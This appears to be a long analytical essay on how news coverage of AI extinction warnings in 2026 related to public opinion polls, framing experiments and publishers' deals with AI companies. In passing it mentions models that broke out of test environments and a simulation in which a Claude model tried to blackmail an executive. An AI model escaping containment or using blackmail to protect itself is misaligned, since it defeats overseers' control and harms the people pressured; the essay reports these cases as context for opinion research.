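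The Express Tribune's headline, that a majority "see risk", is accurate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described seeing a risk as fear, and Futurism described it as terror two days later. Yet someone can think a risk is moderate without fearing it. Excluding the people who chose "moderate" lowers the figure to 37 per cent, which is not a majority. The same thing happened at the end of the month, when Quinnipiac University reported that 73 per cent were "concerned" and International Business Times covered the result as *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

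Other polls followed quickly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out on 18 September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on interviews conducted from 18 to 21 September. The Yeshiva World's *AI Anxiety* (2026) summarised a CNN poll published later that month, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 30 September. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) relayed a Reuters/Ipsos result on 7 October. The next day, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported the AP's own poll, conducted with the research organisation NORC, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

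| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| YouGov and the *Economist* | How serious AI's risks are | "Very serious" to 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| CNN | Feelings about AI's rapid growth | Three-quarters more fearful than hopeful |
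| Quinnipiac | Future AI systems threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether Trump's administration and Congress take AI risks seriously enough | Most voters said no |
| AP-NORC | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

News organisations sponsored or co-sponsored six of the seven polls. After covering a warning for a week, a newsroom commissions a poll about it and reports the results in another story, which keeps the subject in the news after the original event is no longer new. Because the polls were commissioned this way, most of their questions were new in September, and the answers can't be compared with earlier results.

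Small differences in the answers that polls offered produced large differences in apparent support for a halt. Politico gave people two options, and 48 per cent agreed that AI was good enough and that developers should pause, while 31 per cent wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow it down. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown if Politico had offered it.

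### What Quinnipiac's polls can show

Quinnipiac is the best place to look for an effect on opinion, because it had asked one of its September questions twice before. The question was whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The share expecting more harm was 44 per cent in April 2025, 55 per cent in March 2026 and 53 per cent in September.

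Each figure has a margin of error. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March. For an answer near 50 per cent, a simple random sample of *n* people has a margin of about 0.98/√*n*, or 2.6 points for a sample of this size. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a margin of 3.3 points because it allows for the precision lost in sampling and in weighting the answers to match the population. The 1,397 interviews gave about the same precision as 880 from a simple random sample.

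The difference between two polls is less certain than either figure, since both can be wrong. Its margin of error is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. This is less than the sum of the margins because the two errors will seldom both be large and in opposite directions. If the September poll was about as precise as the March poll, the margin on the difference is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points.

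The polls recorded a fall of 2 points, but the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 2.7. They therefore don't show that people became less worried about their daily lives, but they are evidence against a rise of more than about 3 points. The 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 is far too large to be explained by sampling error, and it happened while Coxon was still an unknown employee.

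In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac compares its September figure on whether AI does good or harm with March, but it gives no earlier figure for survival, and its March release includes no such question. The 73 per cent therefore appears to be a first reading, so it cannot show whether concern had recently risen or was already that high.

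In March, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 80 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The "very concerned" share was 38 per cent, the same as the share very concerned about human survival in September. The questions differ, but many Americans were evidently ready to say they were concerned about AI without being asked about extinction, so the September result may not reflect a dramatic jump in concern.

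The flat good-or-harm figure also doesn't prove that the coverage had no influence. News tends to influence people most on things they cannot see for themselves, and they can judge AI's place in their daily lives without it. Someone might find a chatbot useful for recipes and still have started to worry, after reading about Coxon, that its successors will kill everyone. The coverage's effect should therefore appear mainly in answers to the survival question, but there is no baseline to compare them with.

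After three weeks of news about systems escaping control, Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. Fifty-two per cent said humans and 33 per cent said AI agents.

### The longer record on extinction

The baseline for public concern about extinction comes from YouGov, which interviews members of an online panel. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov (2023) asked again on 20 November, the total was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults.

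The figure then fell to 36 per cent in a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a site for marketing professionals. YouGov (2025) reported 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in a survey of 1,112 adult citizens from 27 to 30 June. The last two polls each have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the difference between them is about 5.7 points, and the 6-point rise only just exceeds it. Worry about extinction was moving up and down by several points long before September 2026. Someone who compared the low point of late 2024 with a poll taken after the Coxon episode could therefore credit Coxon with a rise that had already happened.

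A question that begins "how concerned" encourages people to report concern, even with "if at all" added. YouGov noted in 2023 that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. Some of the 46 per cent may worry about human extinction in general.

The most striking change is among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that their concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. With around 300 liberals in each survey, the margin of error after weighting might be 7 points on each figure and about 10 on the difference, so the 19-point rise is well outside it.

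Liberals' views shifted but conservatives' did not, which suggests that the news did not simply frighten everybody who saw it. Conservatives may have seen different news, given how Fox News discusses AI. They may also have taken their lead from President Trump, who dismissed the warnings about extinction. Or the change among liberals may have little to do with September, because the parties were already moving apart before Coxon posted anything. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that trust in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, while it rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Democrats were also already ahead of Republicans, by 46 per cent to 37, in a different YouGov survey in early 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race.

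Politico's poll complicates the picture of conservatives as unworried. Sixty per cent of Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's, and the two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. However, Politico asked how large people thought the risk was, while YouGov asked how much it concerned them.

The timing of British polls shows the same loop between news and polling. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* opens by asking where the public stands after "a series of warnings" that week. A poll prompted by the news probably measures worry at its peak, and only a repeat months later can show whether the worry lasted.

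### Did the issue become more important?

Agenda-setting researchers measure how important people think an issue is relative to others, which is not quite the same as how much it concerns them. McCombs and Shaw asked voters to name the problems that mattered most, without suggesting any. AI ranked low by that measure just before the summer. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

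Twenty-seven per cent of voters expected AI to end the human race, but 25 per cent held that belief without ranking AI as a top issue. Only about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction did rank it, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a priority. Perhaps they thought extinction was far off, or that no politician could prevent it. Some may not have meant the answer very seriously.

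Repeating that ranking question in late September would have been the proper test of agenda-setting, and the September polls are not a good substitute. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also said it of the environment and the economy. Respondents could call every issue important without having to choose among them. The coverage clearly put AI risk on the agenda of newsrooms, pollsters and at least one senator, but whether voters came to rank it higher has not been measured.

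### Other explanations

Even if worry about extinction did rise in September, Coxon and the coverage of his posts may not have been the cause. The summer's incidents are the obvious alternative explanation, but they too would have affected public opinion mainly through the news. Hardly anyone outside the companies could have known that a model had broken out of its test environment except through an announcement that journalists reported.

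Growing personal experience of AI is a weaker explanation. Quinnipiac found that between April 2025 and March 2026 the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent, and the share who had used it to analyse data from 17 to 27 per cent. Pessimism about AI's effect on daily life rose over the same months. But people who use AI most tend to like it more. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 per cent of those who used it at least weekly expected it to affect society positively and 27 per cent negatively, while 47 per cent of all Americans expected a negative effect. More use should therefore have made opinion more favourable, unless new users are very different from earlier ones. Still, Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI.

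Fear for jobs fits the timing better. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026, and people who have turned against AI because of work may readily agree that it threatens other things too. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was job losses, including his own. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults, who had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs.

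The election campaign is another possible explanation. Candidates were arguing about data centres in several major races, and in March Americans already opposed having one in their community by 65 per cent to 24. Voters who heard daily about AI and electricity bills may have become more receptive to other complaints about AI. Coxon, Amodei's essay, the campaign and the first wave of poll stories arrived within a few weeks of each other, so national polls taken afterwards cannot separate their effects.

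### Were the warnings marketing?

Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of playing up the danger of their products because it makes them sound powerful. The AP raised this suspicion in the version that *Fortune* carried, along with Coxon's denial that his fears were a "marketing stunt". A related suspicion is that a company that presents its technology as hazardous may gain a say in how officials regulate it, and can argue for requirements that smaller rivals could not afford. On this view, journalists who repeat the warnings give unsupported claims free advertising.

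This is hard to believe as an account of Coxon's motives. He said publicly that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, gave up his job and left the industry. Anthropic has long marketed itself as the more careful company, so a resignation over safety damages that image. Hubinger still works there and has a stake in its success, but he said the company has no plan for the central problem in its field, which a marketing department would be unlikely to announce.

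Amodei's essay is more ambiguous. His company, Anthropic, was preparing to go public when he asked all the top American developers to slow down together. That would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, because it would hold back its competitors too. But if Coxon is right about the race, a frightened executive would ask for the same thing, since stopping alone would give someone else the lead. Altman and Musk's support could also reflect either alarm or self-interest.

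The companies' gains are easier to observe than their intentions. In mid-September, the Express Tribune reported in headlines that OpenAI was considering a $1.2 trillion funding round, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. Anthropic filed to sell its shares about seven weeks after Coxon resigned. The warnings plainly did not frighten investors away. But financing on that scale takes more than a week to arrange, and investors also had the companies' revenue to consider, so the headlines don't show that talk of extinction helped the companies raise money.

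However, OpenAI gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a real commercial sacrifice whether fear or embarrassment prompted it. Sanders promised legislation that would halt the companies' main work. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 per cent would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If the warnings were meant to win public affection, they had not succeeded. Quinnipiac's March release reports no figure for trust in those leaders, so it is unclear whether September's events caused the distrust or it already existed.

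The standards body would be the strongest evidence for the regulatory version of the charge if it replaced the independent standards that most people want, but weak evidence if the companies used it to agree on tests that outsiders then enforced. Trump's opposition to slowing down made a strict federal law unlikely in the short run, which left more room for rules that the companies wrote themselves.

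In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the leaders were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. Landymore describes the sceptics as a "loud minority" and concludes that the public is largely "buying" the warnings. But a quarter of adults is not such a small minority, and a poll cannot establish whether an executive is sincere. Taken together with Quinnipiac's result, Politico's suggests that many people distrust these executives but believe them anyway, perhaps because they are speaking against their own apparent interest.

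### What readers had to judge with

The coverage gave readers little help in judging whether the warning, though sincere, was right. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a personal estimate, with no measurement behind it that a journalist could check. Stanciuc did caution readers about what such a number does and does not represent. The AP left the figure out, so its readers didn't see a guess that looked precise, but they also missed the most newsworthy thing an insider had said.

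Neither version of the AP story quotes a researcher from outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Türk and Sanders could call for government action, but they could not judge whether Coxon was right that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". The summer's break-outs were the one part of the story that had already happened and that a reporter could investigate, but the AP gave them one short paragraph, mostly about the reaction to them. A few sentences on what the models had done, how the companies noticed and what else would have had to go wrong to cause a catastrophe would have told readers more than another expression of alarm.

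So the complaint that readers had no means to judge is better founded than the complaint that they were reading advertising. It is harder to establish how much they understood. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about it ending the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and Rutgers found that people's actual knowledge of AI did not match their own estimates, so the difference may not mean that knowledge leads to worry.

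## What experiments show about reading AI coverage

Experiments can isolate the effect of news about extinction because researchers decide who reads what, whereas the polls of September 2026 could not separate that effect from those of other events at the time. Few researchers have run such experiments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent were ordinary surveys, and only 12.4 per cent, about 31 studies, used survey experiments of any kind.

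### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. They wanted people to talk about the harm AI was already doing. Philosophers call this the distraction argument. Applied to a person reading the news, it has four steps:

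1. Stories about existential risk make readers take an AI catastrophe more seriously.
2. People have only so much concern to spend on AI, so more concern about catastrophe leaves less for harms such as biased decisions and misinformation.
3. Readers of these stories therefore care less about present harms.
4. When the public cares less, companies and governments do less about those harms.

Another version of the argument does not involve readers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from opinion pieces and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns the attention of companies and legislators to the future. Its second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. An experiment on readers cannot settle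 these claims about institutions, but it can test the first three steps of the version that involves readers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and nobody took part twice. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the topic would vary but not the tone or political slant.

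In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up an outcome's probability with its impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how people who had read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group.

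| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by chance, so the researchers used a stricter threshold for significance. An asterisk marks the results that met it.

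The first step of the argument holds up, since five headlines raised people's ratings of what AI could do by about a quarter of a point, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. The effect is a little less certain than its marked statistical significance would imply, because on a ten-point version of the same question in June the rise was 0.31 points, which is proportionally smaller and did not meet the stricter standard for significance.

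The evidence mostly doesn't support the third step. Five of the six results for present harms are rises, though only one of them is significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the stricter standard (an adjusted *P* value of .051, against a threshold of .05). That is close enough to take seriously, but the larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 on the same question, and its *P* value implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The May experiment differed in that half its participants were British and each participant rated one statement about present harms instead of several. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, so if the headlines did distract people from present harms, the effect was small.

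Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and thought those harms more likely, whichever headlines they read. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three questions was about worry. Participants also gave catastrophe and present harms about the same score for impact, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps they found it hard to picture, or rated its impact lower because they doubted it would happen.

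A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the finding as evidence that one worry about AI tends to add to another. The significant rise of 0.18 in February fits that view, but the smaller rise in June could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that concern about present harms barely changed. The post also notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so if the researchers had a bias, it probably ran against their result.

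Hoes and Gilardi tested the second step, that concern is limited, less strictly than critics would want. Participants could give every harm a high score. Some ranked harms by impact or likelihood, but putting one harm first did not require them to give anything up. A stricter test would have participants divide a fixed budget between safety research and enforcing discrimination law, or choose one bill for parliament to debate.

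The survey may also have counteracted some of the distraction it was meant to detect, because people who had just read about extinction were then asked about bias, misinformation and job losses by name. Readers don't normally get that reminder. If an editor fills the one space on the front page with an extinction story, a reader may see nothing that day about hiring software. Agenda-setting works by influencing which problems come to mind, and a question that names the problem cannot measure that. The three ratings also don't measure the fourth step, from public concern to action.

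### Human-like language and alarming content

Several of the headlines about GPT-6.1 Astra and similar models described software as if it were a person who had lied or cheated. Critics say such language gives readers a false idea of what AI is. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes opinions.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected 900 responses from Americans on Prolific with no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of extracts from three articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each packet came in two versions. Participants given the language model packet read either that nobody fully understands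 how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who was to blame when AI caused harm and whether it would replace doctors and teachers. They analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the observed answers are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it makes some. With both technologies combined, Bayes factors of about 4 to 9 favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

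This is moderate evidence that a single reading of human-like language has little effect. Hou and colleagues found no effect on blame, whereas Petersen and Almor found that such language affects whom people hold responsible. But Hou and colleagues edited neutral explanatory articles, changing "the model answers" to "the model outputs an answer". They did not test words such as "stole" or "lied", which headline writers like and which add a moral judgement to the human comparison. Those words may have a larger effect.

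Another 97 of the 815 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained unedited extracts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* feature on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The researchers included the packet to check that opinions could change at all in one sitting.

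| Question | Change after the Doomsday packet | Same wording before and after? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is good for society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | Yes |
| How much safety testing can achieve (five-point scale) | −0.32 | No |
| Whether humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | No |
| Rank of the user in responsibility for harm (1 = most, 3 = least) | +0.02 | No |
| Rank of the developer | +0.05 | No |
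| Rank of the AI system | −0.07 | No |
| AI will match or beat human doctors | −4 percentage points | Yes |
| Would rather have AI manage medical treatment | −6 points | Yes |
| AI will match or beat human teachers | +4 points | Yes |
| Would want AI to do most teaching | −4 points | Yes |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 points | Yes |
| AI can be an adequate substitute for human interaction | −3 points | Yes |

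The thirteenth outcome, an average of the six questions about replacing people, did not change. Only the first two shifts in the table were clearly more than chance. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

Hou and colleagues call the packet's effect substantial, a word that fits their certainty about the effect better than its size. A fall of 0.40 is a tenth of the scale's range, and elsewhere in the paper they treat half a point on such a scale as a "small but meaningful" effect. They also report strong evidence that Doomsday readers later used more human-like language about AI in their own writing, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

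For this packet, the researchers compared the same people before and after reading, a design with well-known weaknesses. People may answer differently simply because they are answering a second time. They may also guess what the researchers expect, which is easy after reading seven pages on the dangers of AI.

The changes in wording are a bigger problem. On loss of control, participants judged mild statements before reading, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions, and stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell among the readers of every packet, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the four ordinary ones. It fell least among doomsday readers, so they had become more worried compared with everyone else. Taken at face value, the figure for loss of control wrongly implies that alarming articles made people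 less afraid of losing control of AI.

The same comparison strengthens the two main results. Readers of the ordinary packets became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by about 0.10 points on average, and more confident in safety testing, by about 0.19. Compared with them, the Doomsday readers fell by about half a point on both questions. The researchers had assigned the packets at random, so this is a better estimate than the before-and-after change. It is still imperfect because the comprehension test removed only 3 of the 100 Doomsday readers but 38 of the 200 who read the plain version of the language-model packet, so the remaining groups may no longer have been quite alike.

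The result also can't show which part of the packet affected readers, because the packet differed from the others in subject, sources and tone. Readers might have responded to the arguments about extinction, to Hinton's authority or to the blackmail story, and an editor deciding how to cover AI risk would want to know which.

The comprehension test showed that people can absorb facts from this kind of coverage. One question was what sort of experiment had produced the blackmail (an artificial simulation). But the researchers used the test only to remove careless readers. Both their experiment and Hoes and Gilardi's measured concern and belief, but neither tested whether participants ended up with a more accurate idea of how dangerous AI is.

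### Benefits, harms and how soon they arrive

Readers can notice that an article is slanted and still change their minds very little. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,151 people in Germany a short mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside factory staff. The article was either positive or negative and dealt with jobs, workers' autonomy or safety. Participants noticed the slant, and their ratings of the article as positive or negative differed by 69 per cent, but their opinions of the robots differed far less. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who read a negative article scored the robots 55.8 for safety, compared with 61.4 among those who read a positive one. The gap was 2.0 points for benefits and 3.2 for overall value.

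The paper labels the safety scores "perceived risks", but the answers to the individual questions show that a higher score means safer. This mislabelling also affects the paper's conclusion that a negative article turns risk into a "dealbreaker" which benefits cannot outweigh. When the scores are read as safety scores, the figures suggest the opposite, because after a negative article, benefits counted for more among people who thought the robots unsafe.

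The articles also made different claims, not just different emphases. One version of the safety article reported that severe injuries could fall by 30 per cent, and the other that they could rise by 30 per cent. Readers who believed these claims had good reason to disagree about safety. Because every participant read an article, the experiment can't show whether the negative articles worsened opinions or the positive ones improved them.

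Shorter messages have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested single-sentence messages about AI on Americans. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among those who read that it could improve lives, 55 per cent among those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity", and 58 per cent among those who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

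Some readers now first learn about a subject from an AI-written summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health questions. Some pages included an AI-written summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with having no summary, a summary of benefits made attitudes towards the issue more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and a summary of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. A rise of 0.25 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 60 per cent of it.

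Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do by 0.21 standard deviations and which policies they supported by 0.23. Summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. When Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary directly, the difference could have been chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that summaries of harms are more persuasive. The topics were all health topics, so the experiment is better evidence about the format than about AI risk.

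Most of these texts gave only one side. *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* describes an online experiment using news that presented both the benefits and the risks of AI. The experiment varied whether the news described these effects as arriving soon or in the distant future. Readers saw greater risks, but no greater benefits, when the effects were described as near. A story about extinction could therefore alarm readers more if it says superintelligence may be two years away than if it makes the same arguments without a date.

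Campaigners have drawn a practical lesson from the same tendency. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health engage the public better than warnings about extinction. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and are reasonably looking for messages that mobilise people, but a message can do that without helping people judge which risk is larger. Their advice is also compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, because warnings about extinction may be poor at recruiting people and still not reduce anyone's concern about jobs.

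| Study | Sample | Text | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK | Five headlines on existential risk, or none | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Hou and colleagues, wording | 718 Americans | Articles with or without human-like language | 13 views of AI | Little or none |
| Hou and colleagues, content | 97 Americans | Three articles on AI's dangers | AI's effect on society | −0.40 on a five-point scale, before to after |
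| *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* | Online participants | Balanced AI news set in the near or distant future | Perceived risks and benefits | Near future: greater risks, no greater benefits |
| Brauner and colleagues | 1,151 people in Germany | Negative or positive article on workplace robots | Perceived safety | 5.6 points out of 100 lower after a negative article |
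| Xu and colleagues | 2,004 people | AI-written search summary, or none | Attitude to a health issue | About a quarter of a standard deviation towards the summary |

The experiments used different measures, but the effects were similar in size. Where a text had a measurable effect on a fixed scale, it moved the average answer by 5 to 10 per cent of the scale's length. Someone who was neutral about AI might become slightly negative, but hardly anyone went from enthusiasm to dread.

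### Why effects outside the laboratory may differ

Laboratory experiments overstate the effect of news articles because participants have to read them. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 each, showed the text in a window that prevented copying, and tested them on every article. Newspaper readers can stop after the headline, and most people never open the article. Required reading also reaches people who would normally avoid the subject, and their views may change more than those of people who follow AI closely.

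Effects can also fade. Hou and colleagues asked for opinions again in the same session, and Brauner and colleagues did so in the same questionnaire, when the text was still fresh and nothing had contradicted it. A shift of 0.40 on a five-point scale might last for years or disappear within hours, and these experiments would produce the same figure in both cases.

Repetition works in the opposite direction. A person who followed the news in September 2026 encountered the idea of extinction many times, from a researcher, two chief executives and several pollsters, while a Prolific experiment lasts one session. Hou and colleagues and Brauner and colleagues both say that effects may build up with repeated exposure. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues came closer to ordinary life in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* by surveying the same Americans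 more than once. They found that use of technology news predicted later changes in support for AI. But those people had chosen their own news, so whatever drew them to it may also have changed their opinions.

Earlier exposure can also hide an effect. The control group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read no headlines during the survey but had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder had a similar problem with inflation, which already worried their viewers.

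Outside the laboratory, people who hear a researcher's warning soon hear a president dismiss it, and the two messages may partly cancel out. The search experiment suggests that they need not cancel completely, since the summaries shifted attitudes even though other results were on the same page. A summary of harms was also more persuasive at the top of the page than in the middle, so the message people see first may have an advantage.

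Finally, participants in survey experiments read alone, so these experiments don't capture the effects of discussion. In King, Schneer and White's experiment with real news outlets, articles set off public discussion. A story that frightens one person can reach friends who never read it, but friends may also talk each other out of a fear, so it isn't clear whether survey experiments overstate or understate the effect of coverage.

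### From readers to the public: a hypothetical estimate

A rough calculation can connect an effect on readers with a change in public opinion:

change in opinion = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 per cent of adults read or watch at least one full story about AI and extinction during a week of heavy coverage. Among them, the share who are very concerned immediately rises by 10 percentage points, and 30 per cent of that rise remains a month later. The share of all adults who are very concerned is then 1.2 percentage points higher than before the coverage (0.40 × 10 × 0.30).

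| Hypothetical case | Share reached | Immediate effect on readers | Share that lasts | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5 points | 10% | 0.1 points |
| Middle | 40% | 10 points | 30% | 1.2 points |
| High | 70% | 15 points | 60% | 6.3 points |

None of the assumptions is extreme, but the high case is 63 times the low one because the uncertainties in the factors multiply. People could therefore cite the same experiment to argue that the media are terrifying the public or that nobody is listening.

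In the middle case, the change would be 1.2 points, which is too small for the polls to detect. The margin of error on the difference between two Quinnipiac polls was about 4.7 points. To detect a 1.2-point change, a pollster would need more than 13,000 people in each of two simple random samples. But 1.2 per cent of American adults is about three million people, enough to matter to a campaign group or in a close election.

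The effect builds up when heavy coverage recurs. Suppose an equally heavy week comes every month, each raises concern across the population by 4 points (0.40 × 10) at first, and 30 per cent of the accumulated effect lasts until the next month. Concern then settles into a cycle. It is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 5.7 points, above its starting level just after each heavy week, and about 1.7 points above it just before the next. A poll taken just after a heavy week would therefore measure an effect more than three times as large as one taken just before the next.

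The formula assumes that the people coverage reaches are typical of everyone else. But many who finish a long article about extinction were probably very concerned already, so the article cannot add them to that group. Accounting for them would lower the estimate, and counting people who hear about the story from a friend would raise it.

Of the three factors, researchers know least about how much of the effect lasts. This would be among the easiest to measure, since they could ask the same participants the same questions a month later.

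## Business publishers' deals and conferences with AI companies

Outside the experiments, publishers choose what people read, and many of them now take money from companies that their reporters cover. OpenAI pays the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, Anthropic has sponsored an Axios conference, and donors who fear an AI catastrophe help to pay reporters at well-known newsrooms. Each of these payments could bias coverage, but the payments alone don't prove that anyone slanted the news.

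### Licences and lawsuits

A content licence lets an AI company use a publisher's articles to train its models, to answer its users' questions, or both. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) put the number of such deals at about 280 by April 2026, including those with copyright owners of every kind. Business outlets have signed many of them. Press Gazette, a British trade site that tracks the deals, lists agreements by the *Financial Times* with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, by Reuters with Meta and Microsoft, and by *Fortune* with Perplexity, an AI search company.

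Publishers seldom announce the price of their deals with AI companies, so most known figures come from press reports. The trade site Digiday and a research paper, *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), have collected some of the terms.

| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (*Wall Street Journal*) | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Press Gazette |
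| News Corp | Meta | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | Press Gazette |
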